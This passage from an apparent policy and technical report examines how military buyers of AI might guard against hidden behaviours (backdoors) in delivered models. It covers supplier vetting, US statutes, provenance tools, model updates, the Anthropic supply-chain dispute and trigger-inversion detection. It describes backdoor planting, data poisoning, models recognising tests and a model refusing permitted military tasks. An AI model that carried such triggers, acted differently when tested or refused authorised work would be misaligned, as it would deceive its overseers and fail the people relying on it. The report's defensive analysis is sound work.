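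Two earlier reviews show that careful reading can find weaknesses in a developer's report. In March, METR (2026) examined an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's main disagreement was that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence from alignment tests. A hidden behaviour that stays dormant during tests weakens that evidence in the same way. In May, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report, on automated research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR updated both reviews to cover changes that Anthropic was making to the reports.

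Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers. METR could publish its broad conclusions, say that redactions had occurred and describe in general terms what was missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

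A defence ministry that relied on such a review would have to trust the reviewer's judgement about evidence the ministry could not see. Unlike the public, it can employ assessors with security clearances and make their access a condition of the contract. It would need to agree this before signing and specify access to the training data, the logs and the weights themselves, because a right to read the supplier's report would give its assessors no more access than METR had in October.

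## Rules on who may supply

An assurance case depends on the supplier's records, which a dishonest supplier can falsify. Defence ministries have long dealt with this problem by choosing their suppliers carefully. If nobody can show that a component is free of hidden behaviours, the buyer can insist on getting it from people who seem unlikely to have inserted any. Security services have decades of practice in vetting a supplier's owners, employees and premises, whereas engineers are poor at judging whether a model's weights contain hidden behaviours.

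### The trusted foundry

The best-developed scheme of this kind concerns microchips. A dishonest foundry, a factory that makes chips from other companies' designs, could add a few transistors that disable the chip on a secret signal. These would be hard to find among the billions of transistors in a modern chip. The most thorough inspection strips a chip layer by layer, which destroys it and gives little evidence about the next chip made.

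By the early 2000s much of the world's chip production was moving to Asia. In 2004 the US Department of Defense and the National Security Agency contracted with IBM for access to its plants in the United States. The scheme later grew into a network of several dozen firms, which the Defense Microelectronics Activity, a department laboratory, accredits as trusted suppliers. Department policy directs programmes to these firms for chips that are custom-made for military use and perform a critical function. The policy does not cover ordinary commercial chips, which many weapons also contain.

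A firm can be accredited for one stage of chip production, such as design, fabrication, packaging or testing, and not for the others. Assessors ask whether the firm's staff and buildings have security clearances, who can open the design files, whether the firm can account for its materials from arrival to dispatch, and how it would maintain supply in a crisis. They approve the organisation and its practices, but do not certify that any particular chip is free of tampering.

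Accrediting labelling firms would be a fairly modest extension of this idea. For the drone in case A, the firm would need cleared staff, a secure room and a log of who labelled each of the 100,000 pictures. A cleared employee could still falsify labels, but would first have to pass vetting, and the log would link them to every false label. Case B is much harder because the base model learned from web pages written by strangers, whom no security officer can vet.

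Models also have no design that specifies what their weights should be, whereas the buyer of a custom chip can compare the finished circuit with its design. However, it is easier to check that every copy of a model is the same. A dishonest foundry could tamper with one chip in a hundred, but a buyer can compare hashes to confirm that all the drones carry identical model files, and therefore identical behaviour.

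The trusted foundry scheme has caused problems that its founders may not have expected. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, which belonged to an Abu Dhabi state fund, so the department had to decide whether it could still trust its most important trusted factory. GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced generation of chips in 2018. By about 2020, department officials were arguing for relying more on evidence about each chip and how it was made than on a short list of approved plants. A similar list for AI could cut armed forces off from the best models even faster, since models go out of date within months.

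### Two legal definitions

Two American statutes let officials exclude a company from a purchase because of supply-chain risk. Section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code began as a 2011 defence provision. Section 4713 of title 41 dates from 2018 and applies across the federal government.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
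| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of an unwanted function, extraction of data, other manipulation |
| Products | National security systems, such as those used for intelligence or in weapons | Information technology and telecommunications more broadly |
| Who decides | The defence secretary or the head of a military department | The head of a federal agency |
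| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required | Required, with 30 days to respond, unless the matter is urgent |

The malicious insertion of an "unwanted function" is a good description of a hidden behaviour. Both definitions apply from design to maintenance, so they can cover tampering with an update as well as with the original component.

One statute's definition covers sabotage by "any person", and the other's covers sabotage by "an adversary". An employee who sabotages a model out of spite clearly falls under the first definition but may not fall under the second. Courts have had to interpret both statutes in the Anthropic dispute.

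Officials can use these powers without finding a trigger, because the statutes require only a risk of tampering, not proof of it. An intelligence report about a company's owners could be enough. Section 3252 also lets the department bar a prime contractor from using a particular subcontractor. But neither statute requires anyone to examine a model, and officials can exclude a supplier only if they already suspect it. In case A, nobody has reason to suspect the labelling firm.

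### The 2026 defence authorisation act

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defence policy. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and three of its sections address who may supply AI and how securely suppliers must work.

Section 1512 requires a department-wide security policy for AI. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks and malicious code in model files. It must also include standards for testing and auditing AI systems, so that the systems withstand corruption and unauthorised manipulation. The department could use those standards to require a search for triggers, but the section does not require it to do so.

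Section 1513 requires a security framework that covers data poisoning and adversarial tampering. The framework must protect assets including weights, source code, training data, training methods and the software used to judge whether a model is trustworthy (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The department must then change its procurement rules so that contractors follow the framework when they develop, deploy, store or host AI for it.

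Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) links both sections to something very like a hidden behaviour. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, argues that the new policy and framework could help the department prepare for attackers who design a model to pursue the wrong goals, or who poison its training data so that a trigger brings out such behaviour. The wording seems to support this, though much depends on what the department writes.

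Section 1513 suggests that Congress was thinking mainly of thieves and hackers. It directs the department to prioritise the most capable systems, which are likely to interest attackers most. An object recogniser small enough to run on a drone might be a low priority, even though an enemy would gain a great deal by sabotaging it. The clause on insider threats refers to the department's own workforce, but the people best placed to insert a hidden behaviour work for the supplier. The department must also weigh the security benefits of any new rule against how much it would slow AI development.

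Section 1532 prohibits the department from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban also covers systems from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for work such as counterterrorism. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* adds that contractors may not use the prohibited systems either. Such a ban requires no evidence about any particular model, although its supporters can cite later studies of DeepSeek's outputs.

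### Which deadlines the department met

The security policy under section 1512 was due within 180 days, by 16 June 2026, and an update to Congress on section 1513 was due the same day. The review of the department's AI security practices, including its use of models from countries of concern, was due by 31 August. In early August, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described that review as still due.

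There is no clear public confirmation that the department met any of these dates. It may have met them without saying so publicly, since both sections call for reports to congressional committees and neither requires publication. Either way, a programme office cannot write a policy into a contract until it has seen the policy.

The framework under section 1513 has no deadline. *CMMC for AI?* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) compares it with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for checking that defence contractors protect sensitive data. That scheme originated in the act for fiscal 2020, and the department finalised it only in autumn 2025.

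Section 1513 directs the department to build on existing frameworks, including this certification. But on 13 July 2026 the department suspended the certification's second phase, due to begin on 10 November, and started a review meant to reduce the burden on contractors, the Washington Examiner reported. The AI rules may therefore have to be based on a scheme that the department is partly rewriting.

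### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed requiring the largest suppliers to report more. Their October bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, would set a $100 million threshold for AI deals and give the department 180 days to issue the regulations.

Vincent reported that, besides meeting the 72-hour deadline for security incidents, companies would have to report a vulnerability in a model, or worrying behaviour by it, within seven days of discovering that it was material. They would also have to certify at least once every 90 days that the information they had given was still accurate and complete.

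Regular certification has some value for the vendor in case C. If an employee tampered with the model and colleagues found out, the vendor would have to tell its customer or lie. A knowingly false certificate might also help the government prove fraud, and so keep its remedies after acceptance. But the reporting periods begin with a discovery, so a vendor that has noticed nothing will certify in good faith every 90 days.

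The threshold leaves out many suppliers. Domino's $99.7 million Navy deal falls just under it if officials count the deal on its own, and the labelling firm in case A would be far below it.

An earlier Gillibrand bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 2 June, is closer to the subject. The incidents it lists include poisoned training data, altered checkpoints (saved copies of a model), the discovery of a "backdoor" and unauthorised changes to the mechanism that delivers updates. The bill defines covered contractors as only those firms that develop or provide frontier models, so this list would help with case C more than with the drone.

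The Banks-Gillibrand proposal had not become law by mid-October, and its best chance is probably the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) reproduces the Senate committee's version of that act, in which section 1634 covers insider-threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* also describes the reporting duty as part of the annual defence bill.

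That bill has moved slowly. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that on 14 July senators voted 50 to 46 in favour of moving towards debate, short of the 60 votes needed. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had got only as far as the Senate committee.

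The final text could also be weaker. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Ronny Jackson offered in June, would have the department issue advice on vetting staff and controlling access. It has no $100 million threshold, so it would cover smaller contractors too, but it expressly makes the advice voluntary.

### What provenance tools prove

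Supplier rules depend on knowing who the suppliers were. Provenance tools record this, and engineers have adapted several from ordinary software.

To sign a file digitally, the developer computes its hash and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a standard tool for signing models.

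Signatures are useful against impostors. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model to give a false answer about the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the name of the real developer. A user who required EleutherAI's signature would have rejected the file.

A signature shows that a file has not changed since the developer signed it, but not that the file was clean at that point. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had broken into the systems of SolarWinds, an American software company, and added malicious code to an update before the company signed it. Thousands of customers installed the update, which had a valid signature.

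A bill of materials lists what went into a product. For a model, it can name the base model, the datasets, the software libraries and the firms involved, with a hash for each file. Two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. The supplier writes the list, so it proves little by itself, but if somebody found a hidden behaviour in a popular base model, a ministry with good lists could identify every drone and planning tool built on it in an afternoon. According to Bill Sponsor, the Senate's 2027 bill has a section titled "Artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". This section may help fill the gap in release records that Lugo and Davis found.

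A buyer can test a developer's training records. The developer saves the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used in between. An auditor picks a stretch of training, reruns it from one saved copy and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. Small differences are normal because computers do not always round numbers identically. A close match is evidence that the developer used the declared data for that stretch, so the check makes an undeclared dataset harder to hide.

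The record has to include the order of the data as well as its content. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2021 that an attacker could plant a backdoor by changing only the order of clean training examples.

| Tool | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed model | The file has not changed since the key holder signed it | Whether the file was clean at that point |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier says went into the model | Whether the list is true and complete |
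| Training record with a partial rerun | That the declared data and settings produced the stretches rerun | Whether the data was honest |

In case A, all three tools could work perfectly and the drone would still ignore the marked tanks. Even the rerun would reproduce the hidden behaviour, because the false labels are part of the declared data.

### Labellers and other lower tiers

A supplier rule works best on the company that signs the contract. Section 1513, for example, binds only companies that have a contract or other agreement with the department. The labelling firm in case A has an agreement only with the prime contractor, so the new rules would apply to it only if the department required prime contractors to pass them down.

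Some data labellers are hard to identify. In 2019 Lee Fang reported in The Intercept that Google had obtained labels for Project Maven through a company that outsourced small tasks to online workers. The workers did not know what the work was for, and some earned as little as a dollar an hour. A security officer cannot usefully vet such a workforce.

Failing to vet the lower tiers of suppliers sharply limits the benefit of vetting the upper ones. Suppose five firms contribute to a model, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of employing someone who would insert a hidden behaviour. The chance that at least one firm does is about 4.9 per cent. If strict vetting cuts the risk at two of the firms to 0.1 per cent each, the total falls only to about 3.2 per cent, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the other three. The real figures are unknown, but the example suggests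 that a programme office with money for one more check should usually spend it on a firm that nobody has vetted.

The law gives the department some control over suppliers further down the chain. The department can refuse consent to a subcontractor under section 3252, and it can write its own conditions into a contract. Requiring every label to carry a named worker's identity, for example, would be cheap compared with a drone programme.

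### Models that descend from banned ones

Case B raises a different difficulty, because one developer's model can be built from another's. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. Most of what the model had learned still came from DeepSeek. Whether a ban on a developer's AI covers such a model depends on how a lawyer reads words like "developed by". For security reasons the ban should cover it, since further training cannot be relied on to remove a hidden behaviour.

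Conversely, in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released versions of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, that it had trained further on answers generated by its own model, R1. Someone who checked only the original Llama model would have approved these versions.

A contractor might not disclose that its model was built from a banned one, or might not know. If the buyer has the weights, its engineers can compare them with those of well-known base models, because fine-tuning tends to leave a strong resemblance. This check takes fairly little work and does not depend on the supplier's word. It fails when a developer trains a separate model on the banned model's outputs, since the new model need not share any weights with the banned one. An audit of the training data might still reveal where the outputs came from.

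Congress may return to the subject. The Senate's 2027 bill, as Bill Sponsor lists it, has a section on improving the guidance and prohibition on certain AI. Until the rules are clearer, a programme office can ask suppliers to name every base model and every model used to generate training data, and make a false answer a breach of contract.

### The supplier that looked neutral

All these rules assume that the buyer can tell a hostile supplier from a harmless one, which can be difficult. Many governments bought encryption machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG without knowing that the CIA and West German intelligence owned it.

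Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, which scramble messages so that only someone with the right machine and settings can read them. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had supplied the US Army during the Second World War. In February 2020 Greg Miller of the Washington Post, working with the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF, published an account of the firm based largely on internal CIA and German intelligence histories.

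According to Miller, Hagelin agreed in the early 1950s to sell his most advanced machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company released an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. Three years later the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped them hide the purchase.

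More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American dictatorships. Some favoured customers got secure machines, but the rest got ones that encrypted and decrypted messages correctly using methods that American codebreakers could defeat. The designers wanted weaknesses that the usual statistical tests would miss and that would look like human error if anyone found them. Every machine would have passed an acceptance test that only checked whether decrypted messages matched the originals.

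Most of the staff did not know. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages. He had travelled to Damascus to deal with complaints and had apparently repaired the weakness there on his own initiative. Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War of 1982. The company sent its leading mathematician, who blamed an older device and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable, and they continued to buy from the company.

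The BND left the partnership in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until it sold off the assets in 2018. By then the scheme had lasted almost half a century, despite press reports in the 1990s that pointed to a secret arrangement.

Crypto AG would have passed most of the supplier rules described above. No list of hostile countries would have included Switzerland. Vetting would have found most of the engineers honest, and they could have signed accurate-looking certificates in good faith. A digital signature would have correctly confirmed that the machine came from Crypto AG. A thorough inquiry into the owners might have worked, but the CIA and the BND had taken steps to prevent one.

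Frutiger's repair suggests that a skilled person with access to the design could find the weakness. The Soviet Union and China were suspicious of the supplier and never became customers. Refusing to buy is harder with frontier models, since few countries can train their own. A government that distrusts every foreign supplier may have to use a weaker model or none.

### Raising the attacker's costs

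Defenders of supplier rules can accept all of this and still argue that the rules are worthwhile because they make an attack slower and riskier, even if they don't detect hidden behaviours. Without rules, an attacker can upload a poisoned model to a public site for almost nothing and wait for a contractor to use it. If the buyer insists on signed files from vetted firms, the attacker has to steal a key, recruit an employee or buy a company. Each takes longer and involves more people who might reveal the plan.

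Rules on who may supply address a part of the problem that testing barely affects. A passed test hardly changes a buyer's estimate of the chance of sabotage, but the choice of supplier affects the estimate the buyer starts with. If vetting cut the chance from one in a thousand to one in five thousand, it would do more good than another 10,000 clean test pictures.

Nobody can measure how much these rules reduce the risk, because there are no publicly confirmed cases of hidden behaviours in military models from which to work out how often vetted and unvetted suppliers insert them. The absence of incidents is poor evidence that the rules work, since a successfully inserted behaviour also causes no incident until its trigger appears.

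The argument is convincing for a lone vandal or a criminal group with little money, but much weaker for a state. The price of Crypto AG was small for a state, and the company then made a profit, so its victims were in effect paying to have their messages read. A state that bought an AI supplier with a good product could profit in the same way. Attackers can also target whoever faces the weakest rules, currently the labellers, the public web and the publishers of base models.

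Supplier rules also have drawbacks for the buyer. They can exclude the best product, as the trusted foundry scheme did for some chips, and they concentrate purchases in a few approved firms, which makes each firm a more valuable target. The worst outcome would be a programme office that skipped its own examination of the training data and weights because the supplier was approved. A foreign intelligence service that had got a company approved would then avoid the tests as well.

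## Model updates and the Anthropic dispute

A supplier may stay approved for years, but each of its models may be replaced within months, or within days in Project AMMO. Each test covers one set of weights, so after an update its result is only indirect evidence about the model in use.

Suppose each release has an independent one in a thousand chance of containing a hidden behaviour, and the buyer's search would find half of such behaviours. A vendor that releases four versions a year delivers 20 in five years, and the chance that at least one contains a hidden behaviour is about 2 per cent. If the buyer searches only the first version, the chance of missing one is about 1.9 per cent, while searching all 20 cuts it to about 1 per cent. The figures are invented, but searching only the first delivery does little to reduce the risk.

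### What re-testing would have to cover

Testers first need to know what has changed. A language model's answers depend on its weights, the standing instructions that the vendor places before the user's text, the filters that block some requests or answers, and the software tools the model can use. Changing the instructions, filters or tools can alter the answers without changing the weights or their hash. The buyer needs a record of each part and a rule about which changes require a new acceptance test.

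Testers would then repeat the earlier tests to check that the new version still does what the old one did. They would also need new test cases. Even an honest vendor fixes the failures that testers report, so each round of feedback makes the old test set a little less independent.

An update gives testers an earlier version to compare with the new one, which they lacked the first time. They can run both recognisers on the same pictures and look closely at every vehicle that only the old one found. This is harder with a language model, because even a legitimate update rewords nearly every answer. Testers of the planning tool in case B would have to compare decisions, such as which road a convoy takes. The comparison also misses a hidden behaviour if both versions learned it from the same false labels, or if no test input contains the trigger.

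The last job is to search the new version for hidden behaviours, which is the step a hurried programme is most likely to skip. If a full search takes six weeks and a new version arrives every three months, the buyer will always be at least six weeks behind. If updates arrive every few days, testers cannot finish one search before the next version appears. A programme office might reasonably save the full search for large changes, but this works better for accidental faults than for sabotage, since Microsoft's researchers planted a behaviour by modifying only a handful of neurons.

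Refusing updates is also risky, because an old model may keep known security flaws or fail to recognise the enemy's new vehicles. A contract can at least treat each replacement as a new delivery that needs its own acceptance. Without such a term, the parties might argue about whether the buyer's first signature covered every later version.

### Hosted services and fixed copies

How much re-testing can achieve depends on where the model runs.

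| | Vendor's own servers | Partner's cloud | Fixed copy on the buyer's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the model | The vendor, at any time | The cloud operator, using a version from the vendor | The buyer |
| How the buyer knows that the tested model is the one running | The vendor's word, or changes in the answers | The operator's records | A hash of the file |
| Whether the vendor can stop the model | Yes | Only if the operator gives it access | No, but it can withhold later versions |

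A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can retrain it or tighten a filter overnight. It could also recognise the testers' account and give it a clean model while other users get a different one. The buyer can send the same few hundred prompts every day and watch for sudden changes in the answers. This would expose many model changes, but it would reveal a hidden behaviour only if one of the prompts contained the trigger. The contract can also require the vendor to keep a named version available and announce changes, although the buyer has to trust the vendor to comply.

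A buyer with a fixed copy of a model decides when to update it. But even while the weights stay the same, the model's behaviour depends on its input. If a particular date triggers a hidden failure, and every operational order has the current date at the top, the model can behave perfectly until that day and then fail.

### How the dispute began

These differences mattered in 2026, when the US Department of Defense excluded Anthropic from its supply chain. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's language models for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

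In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department asked for the right to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic received formal notices under both supply-chain statutes on 4 March.

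The restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had disclosed them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems. The dispute matters for acceptance testing because the department defended the exclusion by citing what Anthropic might do to its models.

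### The department's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable its software, or alter the model's behaviour in the middle of a military operation, if it felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". He added that the department would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". In a declaration of 17 March he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

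In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the California court that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliver a new version it had already subverted.

This later argument was the better one, and some of the evidence for it comes from Anthropic itself. *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that Anthropic trains Claude Gov to handle classified material that the commercial version may refuse. A vendor can therefore use training to influence what a military customer's model will do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, found that the commercial version refused some of its prompts. Nothing in the court record suggests malice, and Anthropic worked with its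 partners to solve the problem. But a similar refusal during a battle could lead to deaths, whatever the reason for it.

The department could add that Anthropic's strong moral objections to some military uses gave it a reason to train the next model against them. A better contract might not help. The government argued that, whatever the department's contractual rights, the company could "surreptitiously" change the model to reflect its own moral and policy judgements. The department might not discover the change until it needed the model most.

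### Anthropic's case

Anthropic replied that it had no back door or kill switch. Once Claude was running in the department's classified systems, the company could not reach it, see how people used it, or change it. The weights were static, and the only way to update the model was to replace it with a newly trained one. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene during use. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read and which cannot affect the model's answers.

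Anthropic also said that the department could check every new version. Before approving one, the department and outside cloud companies give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.

Anthropic argued that "a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's contract terms" and secretly subverted the supply chain. The department's conduct also suggested little fear of sabotage. It had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months after the designation. On the day the formal notices arrived, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic said the department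 could use ordinary procurement powers to cancel the contracts if it no longer wanted Claude.

The point about saboteurs is persuasive when applied to Anthropic's leaders in early 2026. Crypto AG's hidden owners, who did have something to conceal, kept their customers reassured. The point applies much less to an employee acting alone, or to a company that becomes hostile after losing an argument.

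### The two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. It challenged the designation under section 3252, the defence statute, in a federal district court in California. It challenged the designation under section 4713, the government-wide statute, directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin decided nearly all of the California case in Anthropic's favour. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252, which requires an "adversary". In her view the statute was "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

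Lin accepted that the department may choose its own AI vendor. But she pointed out that many technology suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal. The government had first argued that Anthropic could shut Claude off, then that it could poison an update. Lin treated this change as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext.

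The appeals court reached the opposite result under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continued use of Claude presented a risk covered by the statute. It also found no breach of the Constitution. According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority left the defence secretary to balance the risks of new technology.

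The two results are partly compatible because section 4713 does not require an adversary. They are harder to reconcile on the constitutional questions, since both courts considered the same dispute and much the same memorandum.

### What "manipulate" means

Much turned on one verb in section 4713, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it.

The majority considered the supplier's motive irrelevant. On this reading, a company that retrains a model for reasons of conscience, so that it no longer does what the department wants, creates the same kind of risk as a spy. The statute's wording gives this reading some support, because Congress applied "maliciously" to introducing an unwanted function but not to "manipulate".

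The majority also dismissed the idea that a static model removes the risk, because the department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". A model that nobody may replace is safe from a poisoned update, but within a year or two it could be far behind the models other armed forces use. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

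Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that Congress had aimed the statute at deception and that a supplier that announces its conditions is not deceiving anyone. At the hearing in May, she had said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Her reading also has support in the text, because "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often read such a phrase as covering more of the same kind. The legislative history supports it too. Anthropic noted that the Senate committee's examples were Kaspersky, a Russian software company with alleged links to Russian intelligence, and the Chinese telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying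 on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats.

Both readings cover a supplier who plants a hidden behaviour, because planting one involves concealment. They differ over suppliers who disagree openly. The majority's reading lets officials act on less evidence, which could help when they suspect sabotage but cannot find a trigger. It is also broad enough to cover almost any developer that trains its own next model, so other buyers can learn very little from a designation on that basis about whether a particular model is safe.

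On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full court. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that former defence secretary Leon Panetta was among those who urged the full court to take the case. The September ruling stands for now, and the request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

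### Three separate questions

The litigation ran together three questions that a buyer needs to keep apart.

The California court found that Anthropic could not change Claude once it was running on the department's systems, and the government had stopped arguing otherwise. The finding rested on uncontradicted evidence from Anthropic's own executives. A buyer who wants firmer evidence should get it from whoever operates the servers. The finding also applies only to models running on the buyer's systems, since a vendor that hosts its own model can change it at any time.

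Anthropic has no kill switch, so it could not send Claude a command to stop. This does not rule out hidden behaviours, such as a dormant instruction that someone trained into the weights before delivery.

Nobody disputed that a vendor can shape its next model. Anthropic told the appeals court that it could influence how its models worked for the department "only prior to operational deployment", which is when someone would insert a hidden behaviour. The judges disagreed about the legal consequences. Lin saw no emergency in a future model, because the department decides when to deploy it. The appeals court's majority thought the prospect of future versions was reason enough to exclude the company now.

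Neither ruling settles the technical question of whether the buyer's tests would detect a hidden behaviour in a model update. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that the government had offered no evidence against Anthropic's claim that the existing tests would be sufficient. In a lawsuit, a party that leaves such a claim unanswered usually loses the point. Answering it would have been awkward for the department, which would have had to show that its own tests miss things. Its lawyers instead relied on the description of those tests in their own argument.

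Anthropic's claim is weaker technically than it looked in court. Prompts that imitate real tasks would probably expose a new version that refused every request about targeting, but would be much less likely to expose one that gave subtly bad advice only when an order named a particular strait. The department told the court that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology but did not claim to have found any sabotage. An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it could have detected a hidden behaviour. The appeals court was asking whether the department had enough support for seeing a risk, so it did not need to estimate how often tests would catch a poisoned update.

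The government conceded in California that Claude is technically no riskier than any other black-box model. Excluding Anthropic therefore leaves the third question open for every replacement, including the models from the eight companies the department chose in May for its classified networks.

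## Inspecting a delivered model for triggers

A buyer that has a model's weights can search the model for triggers instead of relying on test inputs that happen to contain one. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's outputs to find an input pattern that would act as a trigger. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model.

Most of the public evidence about both methods comes from TrojAI, IARPA's programme on hidden behaviours. As Reese and colleagues explain, its researchers assumed that an outside firm had built the model and that the buyer could examine only the finished product. The buyers in cases A and B are in this position if their contracts give them the weights. The buyer in case C receives no weights, so it can use almost none of these methods.

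### Trigger inversion

The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers, models that sort whole pictures into classes. It relies on the fact that a small patch is enough to make a classifier label every picture a truck if a trigger for "truck" has been planted, whereas without the trigger someone would normally have to change a large part of each picture.

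For each class in turn, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that sends all pictures to that class. A patch consists of a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a pattern Δ, which holds the colours. Applying it to a picture x gives (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it. For a target class t, the method searches for the m and Δ that minimise:

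Σ L(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ)) + λ·|m|

Here f is the model, and the sum runs over a set of clean pictures. L is a penalty that grows as the model's answer moves away from t. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how heavily size counts. The computer starts with an arbitrary patch and calculates how a slight change to each value would alter the whole expression. It then moves every value in the direction that lowers the expression, and repeats this many times.

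The search produces one patch for each class, and an outlier test flags any that are unusually small. Suppose a simplified version of the drone's recogniser sorts pictures into eight kinds of vehicle and empty ground. The search finds a patch of 20 pixels for empty ground, while the other classes need 86, 92, 96, 100, 103, 107, 110 and 118 pixels. The median size is 100 pixels, and the median difference from it is 8. The test multiplies this difference by 1.4826 to make it comparable with a standard deviation, giving about 11.9. The patch for empty ground is 80 pixels below the median, so its anomaly index is 80/11.9, or about 6.7. Neural Cleanse flags any patch that is smaller than the median and has an index above 2, so it would flag empty ground.

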